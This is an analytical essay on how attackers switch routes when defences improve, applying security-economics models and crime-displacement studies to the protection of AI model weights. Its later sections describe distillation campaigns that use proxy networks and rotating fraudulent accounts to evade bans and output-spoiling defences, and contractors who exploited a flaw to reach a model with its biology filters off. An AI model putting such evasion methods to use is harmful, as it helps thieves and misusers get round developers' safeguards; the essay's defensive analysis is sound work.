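In Gordon and Loeb's model, the chance of an attack stays the same however well the firm defends itself. Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who responds, in a model adapted from one that RAND researchers posed around 1951 for the deployment of weapons. The defender spends first. The attacker then decides how many times to try, knowing that each attempt succeeds with probability *s*. If an attempt costs *c* and a success brings in *G*, the attacker chooses the number of attempts *y* that maximises

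*G*[1 − (1 − *s*)^*y*] − *cy*.

Attacking stops being profitable once *s* falls to 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*), which is about 9.5 percent when an attempt costs a tenth of the prize. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reducing *s* to this threshold the *price of deterrence*.

Before defences reach the threshold at which attacks stop, improving them can bring more attacks. In one of their examples, an attempt costs 1, the prize is 10, and each attempt initially has a 75 percent chance of success. By their formula, the attacker makes the equivalent of about 1.9 attempts. As the defender's spending cuts the chance per attempt to 24 percent, the number of attempts rises to about 3.7. It then falls to zero as the chance drops to the threshold. The overall risk of a breach falls throughout, from about 93 percent at the start to about 63 percent when the attempts peak, and then to zero at the threshold. If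 the attacker had kept to 1.9 attempts, the risk would have fallen faster at first, to about 41 percent when the chance per attempt was 24 percent, but it would still have been about 17 percent at the threshold.

As a result, the defender's best choice is often all or nothing. In another example, both the defender's loss and the attacker's gain are $100,000, an attempt costs $10,000, and the breach function belongs to Gordon and Loeb's second family. If an attempt initially has a 50 percent chance of success, the defender should spend the roughly $24,000 needed to deter the attacker. As the initial chance approaches 80 percent, deterrence rises to about $94,000, and the defender should still pay for it, even though that is nearly everything it stands to lose. Above roughly 80 percent, the defender should spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb's rule would cap spending at 37 percent of the expected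 loss in every case.

Ebel and Mitra conclude that models without an attacker generally lead defenders to spend too little. The size of the effect depends on their assumption that the attacker can keep repeating the same attack at the same price, with each attempt independent of the last. Someone trying to steal weights may not be able to do this, because a failed attempt can expose their foothold or tools. The attacker in their model also can't switch routes, and can only try harder or give up.

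### Making every target equally unattractive

Researchers who study defence against terrorism have modelled a government that protects several sites on a limited budget and a terrorist group that looks at the defences before choosing one site to attack.

Suppose the government knows what the terrorists want. They will attack the site with the highest expected gain, which is the value they put on it multiplied by their chance of success. If one site offers more than all the others, the government can lower the terrorists' best expected gain by moving a little money to that site from a less attractive one. It can keep moving money in this way until no further move would help. At that point it has *equalised* the expected gain across all the sites that receive money, and any site that receives none offers no more than that.

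A developer who hardens tied routes together is doing the same thing. Every route leads to the same weights, so the thief's prospects are equal when the routes cost the same. If one route also led to something else valuable, such as the code for training the next model, the developer would want that route to cost the thief somewhat more than the others.

Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) works out a defender's best allocation in four settings. In the simplest, money spent on one site has no effect on any other. The others cover defences that protect every site, such as intelligence work, threats that are partly natural, such as disease, and uncertainty about which targets the terrorists prefer. In "Blotto" games, where two sides divide their forces among several fronts at the same time, the solutions often require complicated random choices. But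 *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) shows that the solution is always very simple if the defender commits its resources before the attacker chooses. Most security spending follows this order, since a developer builds its defences before the thief looks for a way through them.

Exact equalisation requires knowing what the attacker wants. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) study a defender who can only assign probabilities to the attacker's preferences, while the attacker knows them and sees the defences. Bier (2005), in a less technical account with the same title, notes that the two assets in the basic model could equally be two ways of attacking a single asset, so the model is relevant to routes as well as targets.

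This uncertainty makes the effect of spending less all-or-nothing. When the defender protects one asset better, the attacker becomes more likely to choose the other, but the defender can't be sure of it. Spending on the asset that looks less attractive to the attacker therefore has some value, because the defender may have guessed wrong. At the best allocation, the last dollar spent on each protected asset reduces the expected loss by the same amount.

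The model also implies that an asset can be too secure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two assets matter equally to the defender, but the attacker values A twenty times as much as B. An attack on A succeeds 1 percent of the time and an attack on B 60 percent of the time. The attacker chooses B, since 60 is more than 20 times 1, and probably succeeds. If the defender weakened A until attacks on it succeeded 5 percent of the time, the attacker would choose A and nearly always fail. Bier and colleagues find that a defender may prefer the weaker protection even if stronger protection were free.

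This result may not apply to the theft of weights. It depends on the attacker wanting A badly enough to accept poor odds. A thief who only wants the weights and takes the cheapest route to them has no such preference, so making one route cheaper can never raise the minimum cost of the theft. The result might apply to a thief who favours one kind of attack out of habit or training, but a defender would need to know a lot about that thief before deliberately weakening anything.

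### When to leave something undefended

In the four-route example, the developer spends nothing on the supplier route until the cost of theft reaches 10. Until then, the thief has a cheaper route, so money spent on the supplier route would have no effect, even though that route is not completely safe.

Bier and colleagues reach the same advice in a different way. If two assets differ enough in value and the budget is small, the defender should leave the less valuable one unprotected, even if an attack on it would be certain to succeed. Bier's example is American counterterrorism funding after 2001. Congress guaranteed every state 0.75 percent of the preparedness grants, and about 40 percent of the total was divided equally among the states regardless of risk. An official in a rural county of Washington state complained of receiving equipment that the county would not use and that could have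 gone to Seattle. In Bier's model, such spending is worse than wasteful, because extra protection for unimportant places can push an attacker towards important ones.

Leaving a small town undefended loses at most that town, but a thief who finds one easy, undefended route to a model's weights gets the entire model. So a developer can ignore a route because it is already hard to use, but not because the system it runs through seems unimportant.

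Bier considers a defender with *N* assets that all look alike to it. Each has a 1 in *N* chance of being the one attacked, but the cost of protecting each stays about the same as *N* grows, so when *N* is large enough, the defender should protect none of them. The same arithmetic applies to the 20 tied routes, where the defender has to pay for all of them to protect the one that the attacker picks. Spending makes sense again if a few targets stand out as much more likely to be attacked. Bier calls the defence of large numbers of individual assets hopeless, and suggests making attacks in general less appealing instead, for example through the threat of retaliation.

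Bier models this with an opportunity cost, *K*, which covers everything the attacker gives up or risks by attacking. The attacker strikes only if its best expected gain exceeds *K*. In a model without *K*, the attacker always strikes, so better defences can only redirect the attack or make it less likely to succeed. Adding *K* means they may also prevent it. As *K* rises from a low level, defence becomes more worthwhile because it can now deter the attacker. Once *K* is high, further increases make defence less worthwhile because attacks are already rare.

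Equalisation also needs somebody who can move money between routes. When each asset has its own defender, Bier and colleagues find that the defenders together spend more than a single defender would and end up worse off in total, because each counts diverting an attack to someone else as a success. Bier notes that separate agencies within one government can behave this way. The same could presumably happen inside an AI company if the network team, the physical security team and the people who vet staff are each responsible only for thefts through their own area.

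A defender also has to decide how much to reveal. In Bier and colleagues' model, the defender does better if attackers can see how it has divided its resources. But a developer usually knows more than outsiders about its own weak points. In that situation, as Powell explains in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), spending heavily on a very vulnerable site protects it but may also alert attackers that it is vulnerable.

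### Three ways to fill a security budget

These models let the defender spend any amount, but companies choose among discrete options, such as buying a product, hiring a person or adopting a policy. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (Fielder, Panaousis and colleagues, 2015) compares three methods of choosing among such options. It considers a hypothetical small or medium-sized company whose attackers use tools that anyone can buy online. The company can choose among seven controls, such as malware defences and limits on administrator privileges, each available at several levels of thoroughness. The controls protect against twelve common software weaknesses at three depths in the company's network, with more confidential data at greater depths.

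Each control uses part of the budget and has indirect downsides, such as slower systems, lower morale or the need to retrain staff. Fielder and colleagues judged each method by the expected damage at the weakest target, where an attack would hurt the company most given the controls it had bought. This is close to judging a developer's security by the cheapest route open to an attacker.

The *full game* treats every affordable package of controls as a possible move for the defender and every target as a possible move for the attacker, then solves for the defender's best strategy, which may be a mixture of packages. The *knapsack* method, named after the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size, picks one level for each control so that the weakest target is as well protected as the budget allows. The *hybrid* method first solves a separate small game for each control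 to find the best way to use it against an attacker who will choose the least protected target. It then combines the results within the budget, as the knapsack method does.

In each of these games, the defender tries to equalise the targets so that the attacker is indifferent between them. One control at one level rarely does this exactly, so the solution may mix levels. Fielder and colleagues suggest interpreting the mix as a way to divide up the company's machines. If the solution gives real-time vulnerability scanning a weight of 30 percent, the most important 30 percent of machines get it and the rest get regular scans.

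With no indirect costs, the full game did at least as well as the other methods at every budget and often better, and the hybrid and knapsack methods gave identical results. With ordinary indirect costs, the full game was generally best at small budgets. It fell behind both other methods at budgets between 27 and 32, on a scale where 82 buys every control at its highest level. At larger budgets, only the hybrid method fully covered the weakest target. The other two did not, even at the maximum budget, because they excluded controls whose calculated indirect costs outweighed their benefits.

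This last difference favors the hybrid method less than it appears to, because the comparison scores all three methods on damage alone. The hybrid accounts for indirect costs, such as slow systems and unhappy employees, when it decides how to use each control, but not when it puts the package together. The other methods weigh those costs against security in the final choice, so they may give up some protection to reduce them, which worsens their damage scores. For a company that minds indirect costs as much as the model assumes, the full game's answer may be better.

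The full game's answers are harder to put into practice, though. For a budget of 18, the solution is a mix of four packages with weights of 41.3, 35.5, 23 and 0.1 percent, and someone then has to decide how to apply that mix to several hundred laptops. The knapsack method gives one level for each control, and the hybrid often does too. Fielder and colleagues worry that people would carry out a complicated plan badly and end up less secure than with a simpler plan that is worse in theory. They also include a rule that an AI developer could adopt with any method, which is to buy the cheaper of two packages when both protect the weakest target equally well.

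Their evidence comes from a single case study. They derived the effectiveness of each control from published scores for software weaknesses and did not check it against real break-ins. The attackers in their analysis cannot develop a zero-day or recruit an employee, and all twelve weaknesses are flaws in software. A developer of frontier models would find it harder to fill in the same tables for bribery, suppliers and physical entry, because no comparable scores exist for them.

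## How far attackers switch in practice

The budget arithmetic for tied routes assumes a thief who changes routes as soon as another becomes cheaper. Thefts of model weights are too rare and too secret to test this, but researchers have studied what card fraudsters, terrorists, car thieves and hackers did after their usual method became harder. Criminologists call it *displacement* when offenders move to another place, time, target, method or type of crime. Displacement is full if other attacks rise by as much as the blocked kind falls, partial if they rise by less, and absent if they do not rise. Sometimes unprotected places nearby also become safer, which they call a *diffusion of benefits*.

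### British card fraud after the chip

British banks introduced chip cards between 2003 and 2006. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic strip, and shoppers now typed in a PIN instead of signing. The banks hoped to reduce fraud with cloned cards, lost or stolen cards, and new cards intercepted in the post. The chip did almost nothing to prevent *card-not-present* fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details to buy something online, by phone or by mail order.

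The table gives losses on UK cards in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation. The figures are the card industry's, taken from Electronic Payments International, PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000* (2011) and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2016 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card-not-present | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 226.9 | 432.3 | 423.5 |
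| Cloned cards | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 47.6 | 36.9 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 44.4 | 96.3 | 109.8 |
| Cards intercepted in the post | 72.9 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| Card identity theft | 36.9 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 40.0 | 54.0 |
| Total | 504.8 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 365.4 | 618.1 | 594.9 |

From 2004 to 2006, losses from the three kinds of fraud that the banks hoped to reduce fell by £134.5 million, while card-not-present losses rose by £61.9 million. Even if thieves driven out of the shops caused that whole increase, it offset less than half of the reduction. But by 2008, losses from the three kinds of fraud were only £82.9 million lower than in 2004, card-not-present losses were £177.6 million higher, and total losses were a fifth higher than before the chip.

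Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2020) liken the effect of the new cards to bulldozing a floodplain, but some of the increase in fraud would presumably have happened without the chip, because people were also shopping online far more. Electronic Payments International reports that card-not-present losses rose by 243 percent between 2001 and 2008, while the value of online shopping rose by 524 percent, from £6.6 billion to £41.2 billion. These totals don't show how much of the increase in fraud was due to the chip.

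Cloned cards provide better evidence of switching. The new cards still had a magnetic strip, which cash machines in many other countries read. Criminals kept copying British cards but used the copies abroad. Leyden, a reporter for The Register, put fraud abroad at £121.2 million in the first half of 2008, or 40 percent of all card losses. Part of it came from cloned cards used with stolen PINs on machines that checked only the strip. Over the whole year, fraud abroad came to £230.1 million, almost double the 2006 figure.

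The new system also gave criminals more places to steal a PIN. Customers had previously used PINs only at cash machines, but now they also typed them into shop terminals. Criminals who tampered with a terminal could record the PIN and enough card data to make a strip card. Hardening one route had made another easier to exploit, so the premise that routes are separate did not hold here.

Fraud abroad then fell to £93.9 million by 2010. Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on a blog by Cambridge security researchers, dates the lasting fall in cloned-card fraud to 2009. The industry attributes that fall to the spread of chip terminals outside Britain. In 2025, when only a few regions still relied on the strip, cloned cards accounted for less than 1 percent of card losses. So the thieves who cloned cards kept moving to places that relied on the strip for about as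 long as they could find them. They cannot all have then moved on to another kind of fraud, because total losses in 2010 were the lowest in a decade.

The industry's figures probably understate what criminals took. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, they include losses to banks and shops but not to customers whose banks refused to refund them. Card-not-present losses fell after 2008, which the industry credits to a new password check at online checkouts. But the check came with terms that made customers liable for payments that had passed it, so part of the fall may be losses shifted to customers. Böhme and Moore (2010), who use the card case to illustrate a model of defenders unsure which attack is cheapest, fault the banks for not foreseeing how quickly fraudsters would change tactics.

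Card-not-present fraud now makes up 71 percent of card losses. Banks have added one-time passcodes that customers must enter to approve a purchase, and criminals respond by tricking customers into revealing them. The passcodes have still had an effect. UK Finance counted a record 3.2 million cases in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2016, but the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. Criminals had to commit many more frauds for about the same money, which is consistent with partial switching if each theft takes effort or money.

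The same report contains a newer example. In some scams, a criminal diverts a payment that the victim meant for someone genuine, such as a solicitor. In others, the victim knowingly pays the criminal for an investment or a product that doesn't exist. Banks can now check whether the name on an account matches the intended payee, which helps against the first kind of scam but hardly at all against the second. Losses from the first kind have shrunk from over half of all such scams in 2020 to under a quarter, while losses from the second kind rose by 35 percent in 2025 alone, to £437 million. (People can take years to realise that an investment was fake, so many of the 2025 cases began earlier.)

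### Metal detectors and hijackings

Hijackings of planes fell sharply after American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in 1973, as William Landes documented in a 1978 study. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler then asked what the would-be hijackers did instead. They reasoned that terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as firms do, so when one kind of attack requires more resources, they switch to similar kinds, as Enders explained in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

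Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, divided by method. They fitted a statistical model in which the count for each method depends on past counts for all the methods, and added the dates of six policies to see whether the counts shifted when each policy began. This approach can reveal switching between methods that a study of hijackings alone would miss.

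*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* reports that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats but increased kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. An earlier study by Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, also found fewer hijackings and more hostage-taking of other kinds after the detectors were introduced. International agreements against terrorism had no discernible effect.

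Counting incidents can understate the harm from this kind of switching. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed protected facilities and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer recorded incidents, but the harm to people was greater.

This is the best-known evidence of substitution by determined attackers, but it depends on timing, so anything else that changed in the early 1970s could have affected the same counts. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism. The review accepted that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but said only that attackers may also switch to other attacks, such as assassinations. Some substitution is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

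### Stolen cars in Mexico

Lojack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. If a thief takes the car, the company switches the transmitter on and trackers follow the signal. About 95 percent of stolen cars with the device are recovered. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied its introduction in Mexico, where Ford put it into nine models from 2001, but only in cars sold in four states. Ford dealers advertised this heavily, so thieves could know which models to avoid.

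Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. He compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for local trends. He did not use the other states as a comparison group, since thieves might have moved there.

Thefts of cars protected by Lojack fell by 48 percent, or about 119 a year. In states without Lojack, thefts of the same models rose by 52 percent, or about 22 a year, and therefore offset about 18 percent of the reduction. The increase was concentrated in the nearest states, where the theft risk for those models rose by 156 percent.

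Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear shift to other models and suggests that thieves were supplying a market in parts for particular cars. But his estimates for other models are very imprecise. In the Lojack states, thefts of other models fell by an estimated 298 a year, with a standard error of 236. The estimate is therefore also consistent with an increase of more than 119, which would mean full displacement. The 18 percent is a good estimate of one kind of switching, but the total amount is still uncertain.

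In the United States, Lojack had the opposite side effect. Ayres and Levitt, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found a sharp fall in car theft in central cities, which also protected owners who had not bought the device. Cars carried no sign of it, and thieves could not tell which models had it. They therefore could not switch to an unprotected car, as they can when a lock is visible, so every car became riskier to steal.

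### When crime does not move

Most crime-prevention projects cause less switching than these cases might suggest. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder, for example with better locks, lighting or street design. Many evaluations tested for several kinds of displacement, so there were more than 570 tests in total. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the tests and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by type.

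| What offenders might change | Tests | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Almost half of the tests concerned movement to another place, the only category in which diffusion was more common than displacement. Across the other 300 tests, displacement appeared in 28 percent and diffusion in 17 percent. Only 49 tests concerned a change of method against the same target, which is the closest match to a thief's change of route.

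These percentages also count tests and don't measure how much crime moved. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was consistent with displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends using the numbers as a general guide. Guerette and Bowers could compare the size of the effects for 13 of the studies. When crime moved nearby, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

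Later reviews that pooled effect sizes found the same. Across 40 tests of *hot-spots policing*, which concentrates police on small areas with a lot of crime, nearby areas became slightly safer on average. Reviews of projects in larger areas also found that displacement was uncommon. But most of this research covers only the streets next to the protected area, and only for a short time, so it would miss offenders who travel further or take up a crime that victims seldom report.

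Criminologists explain incomplete switching mainly by the effort it takes. A burglar knows the streets around home, work and friends, and has to learn the entrances, exits and risks of anywhere else. In one set of interviews, only 43 percent of burglars said they would look for another target after being thwarted, and some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

Skill also limits switching. After banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, robberies there fell and bank robberies did not rise. Robbing a bank takes different skills from robbing someone at a cash machine and carries much greater risks. Drug dealers who lose one street corner may find that a rival already controls the next. Offenders often overestimate how far a new measure reaches, which would explain why unprotected places nearby become safer.

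The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects career criminals, people who steal for money and people with a drug addiction to switch more, because they have stronger reasons to look for an alternative. Even they need time to scout new places or learn new methods.

### Macros, sessions and first entry

Attackers have long sent Office documents with malicious *macros*, small programs that run inside a document. In 2022 Microsoft blocked macros in files from the internet, and attackers then moved to other kinds of attachment. An attacker who switches in this way can keep the same mailing list and cover story, and much of the same malware.

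A similar change followed the spread of two-factor login, which requires a code or a tap on a phone as well as a password. After a successful login, a website gives the browser a *session cookie*, a small file that keeps the user logged in. An attacker can set up a fake page that passes everything the victim types to the real site, then copy the cookie the site sends back. Hardware security keys prevent this attack because they check the site's address, but malware on the victim's machine can still steal the cookie.

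Neither case gives a rate of switching. Yearly reports by Verizon and the security company Mandiant give the share of intrusions that began with each method of entry, but the two companies draw on different sets of victims, and each set changes from year to year.

Shares can also suggest switching when there is none. Suppose 40 of 100 break-ins start with a fake email, 30 with a software flaw and 30 in other ways. If a new control stops half of the email attacks and nobody switches, 80 break-ins remain, and the share that starts with software flaws rises from 30 to 37.5 percent. A real increase in the number of break-ins through software flaws can also have other causes, such as the discovery of a serious flaw in a widely used product. To detect substitution, a researcher would need counts of attempts, including failed ones, by the same attackers before and after a new control.

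### A well-funded thief with one target

The reasons that stop a burglar from switching are weaker for an intelligence service that wants one developer's weights. It has the skills and time to try more than one route, and it is unlikely to give up after one failure. The most similar attackers in these studies are probably the Mexican car thieves, who wanted particular models and crossed state lines to get them, and the terrorist groups, which had a cause and more than one way to pursue it.

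Low average rates of displacement are therefore little reassurance to a developer that faces one determined attacker. Car owners are much better off if four in five thieves give up, but the developer needs to know whether that particular attacker has another workable route, which can't be inferred from an average over thousands of opportunists. Diffusion of benefits is also less likely to help, since it depends largely on offenders who misjudge how far a control reaches or decide that the effort is no longer worthwhile.

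The order in which attackers switch probably carries over. Card thieves took the same cloned strips to foreign cash machines, and hackers could put the same malware into a different attachment. Both alternatives let attackers keep most of what they had. A developer that closes one route can expect attackers to turn next to routes that use the same tools, stolen credentials or contacts, and can harden those at the same time. This may be cheaper than hardening every route equally.

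Delay should carry over as well, because even a motivated attacker has to find the new route and prepare for it. A control that a thief eventually gets around may still have added several months of work and several more chances of being caught. The chip gave British banks less of this benefit against cloned cards, because thieves could already use them in foreign cash machines.

Hidden controls may work better than visible ones against attackers who switch targets, because attackers can plan around a control they can see. If they don't know which servers have silent alarms, they face some added risk on every route.

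## Switching from weights to model outputs and research secrets

Mexican car thieves and British card fraudsters kept stealing cars and money but changed where or how they did it. A thief who wants what an AI model can do has more options, because copying the weights is only one way to get it. The thief can train another model on the first one's answers (*distillation*), steal the research methods behind the model, or use the model through an unauthorized login. Another option is to settle for an *open-weight* model, whose maker publishes the weights. Such models cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026.

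| What the attacker takes | What it gives | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The complete model, to run or retrain without supervision | Later versions, and the computers to run it |
| Outputs, for distillation | Training data for the skills the attacker chooses, renewed with each new model | Abilities that the outputs do not pass on, and a good model to train on them |
| Research methods | Help in building this model and later ones | A trained model, and the data, computers and researchers to make one |
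| Access to the running model | All its abilities at once, on the developer's computers | A copy to keep once the developer cuts off access |
| An open-weight model | A copy to keep, without a theft | The abilities of the best closed models |

How well model outputs or research secrets can replace weights depends on the attacker's purpose. A criminal who wants help with a few break-ins needs a working login and would have little use for terabytes of weights. A rival AI company already has researchers, chips and models, so outputs and research secrets may be nearly as useful to it as the weights. They may even be more useful, because the company can sell a distilled model as its own work, whereas somebody might recognise a stolen one. An intelligence service that wants to run the best available model in secret has no full substitute for the weights.

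### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but some companies have been accused of distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of this in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

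Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

A distiller wants some outputs much more than others. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. A model trained on such text can learn how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and such grades can be used to train another model. Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools.

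Anthropic based its accusations on internet addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which it traced to particular researchers. Its post includes no reply from the three companies. Anthropic competes with them and used the findings to argue for American limits on chip exports, which it already supported.

The US government made a broader accusation in September, when a joint advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the original three Chinese companies. The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI development, and claim that it considerably shortens the work and reduces its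 cost.

The agencies' dates are hard to reconcile with their list of source models. They date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used these two for later versions, or the dates may be wrong.

According to the agencies, some of the requests go straight to the developer's API, while others go through cloud providers, aggregators that hide who the user is, or grey-market proxies called "transfer stations". The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. When a developer blocks one pathway, software automatically moves the requests to another.

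Distillers come closer to the costless switching assumed in the theory than any of the attackers in the crime or terrorism cases. They set up their pathways in advance, so losing one costs them little more than the price of a replacement. The agencies advise developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful, but they also report that distillers check the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures. A distiller that notices spoiled answers can presumably change pathway, as it would after a ban.

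MiniMax's behaviour also shows how quickly a distiller can change targets. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to it. MiniMax switched because the new model was better, not because the old one had become better defended. But a company that can redirect millions of requests in a day could just as easily move away from a model that had become harder to distil.

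### What a 90 percent cut in harvested data is worth

Banning accounts one by one does little against an attacker who can replace them, so Anthropic has tried to make Claude's outputs less useful for training. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of the company's report, describes the first attempts. Customers see a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. For Claude Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases the remarks Fable makes between uses of software tools.

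Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the resulting transcripts. Those models improved clearly less on coding and hacking tests than they would have without the defences. The results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that this reduction was measured by the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

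Cutting the data by that much does not reduce copied ability equally. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by the Chinese financial journalist 许 (Xu), reports a comparison that Anthropic made on a test of repairing real software. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent, which is 8.6 points lower. The comparison omits the model's score before distillation, so we can't calculate what share of the benefit was lost by training on summaries.

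The data attackers still collect may also be enough to improve a model. According to the blog, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and they make a model better at coding, hacking or biology. If exchanges fell by the same percentage as reasoning tokens, a 99 percent cut would leave a campaign of MiniMax's size with about 130,000 exchanges and one of DeepSeek's size with 1,500. This comparison is rough because one transcript can contain many exchanges. Still, it suggests that the same percentage cut could stop a small campaign and leave a large one with enough data.

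The distillers can also switch to other developers' models. Xu reports that Anthropic urged other developers to build similar defences, since attackers could otherwise turn to less protected models. The agencies say that the companies already draw on several American developers and try to take the best abilities of each. Even if they get much less from Claude, distillation overall could therefore fall only slightly or not at all.

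Distillers are paying customers, which gives other developers a reason to leave the work of stopping them to Anthropic. According to Xu, Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of their traffic. It has also gone back to charging for requests that its safeguards block, so each failed attempt costs the distiller money. Innocent customers occasionally pay too, but Anthropic charges only for blocks by safeguards that wrongly stop fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests.

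### Research secrets leave by other doors

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insights* for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing that language models needed for a given level of performance, a gain of nearly threefold each year. At that rate, a thief who learned a year's worth of unpublished methods could do as much with its computers as it previously could have with nearly three times as many. The methods would also help with its later models.

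A developer can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, and their size makes them slow to steal. But an important research insight may fit in a sentence, and it exists in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. It can leak through a conversation at a conference or a glance at a screen. Limiting how fast data can leave the network is one of the better protections for weights, but it has no effect on either kind of leak.

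RAND's study of insights, published in July 2026, lists 44 attack vectors, compared with 38 in the earlier study of weights. Participating experts rated recruiting informants, and other routes that rely on people and careless procedures, as highly feasible for every tier of attacker, including amateurs. In the weights study, bribery received the lowest score for amateurs. The ratings probably differ because an employee can give away an insight by accident, without a bribe. If even amateurs can get secrets through people, a developer can't make those secrets much harder to steal by buying only technical controls.

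As their main remedy, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose *compartmentalisation*, in which the developer divides its information, staff and systems so that each insight is in fewer places and fewer people know the whole of it. They define five security levels for insights, each matching one of RAND's tiers of attacker, with stricter compartments at each higher level. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds insider-threat programmes and divided networks. The top two may require isolated, shielded facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication, perhaps with government help.

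Strong compartments reduce productivity because researchers work by exchanging ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more over insights than over weights at these upper levels. A developer can restrict access to a set of files without stopping colleagues from discussing how they made them.

Protecting the weights helps protect research secrets, since weights reveal some of the methods behind them. The security levels for insights therefore build on those for weights, but a developer may reasonably choose different levels for the two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that aims for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights, because it thinks the weights are the likelier target. An attacker capable of threatening the fourth level would then find the insights much easier to steal, and might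 settle for them if it has a large training programme of its own. A criminal gang, which has no such programme, could only sell them.

These ratings are experts' opinions about what attackers could do. They don't show that any attacker who failed to steal a model's weights has gone after its developer's secrets instead.

### Using the model without taking it

In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at companies that label training data had gained access to one of its most capable models, but not to its weights. They exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use the developer's models, and used it outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

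The access path stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to a model called Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic found out through an outside tip and contained the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data.

Two weeks of this might have been as useful as a stolen copy to someone who wanted dangerous answers, and they would not have needed computers to run the model. It would have been much less useful to a state that wants a model for years. None of the usual protections for weights would have helped, because the weights never moved. The contractors seem to have used what was within reach, and nothing in The Next Web's account suggests they tried to get the weights first.

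The same contractor platforms offered an even easier way in. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological filters did not run on them, and about 50,000 people, vetted by outside companies, had access. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these companies. Afterwards, Anthropic had a Claude model search the transcripts for harmful biology. Excluding traffic from Anthropic's staff and deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts as high risk. Staff read them all and found no clearly concerning misuse.

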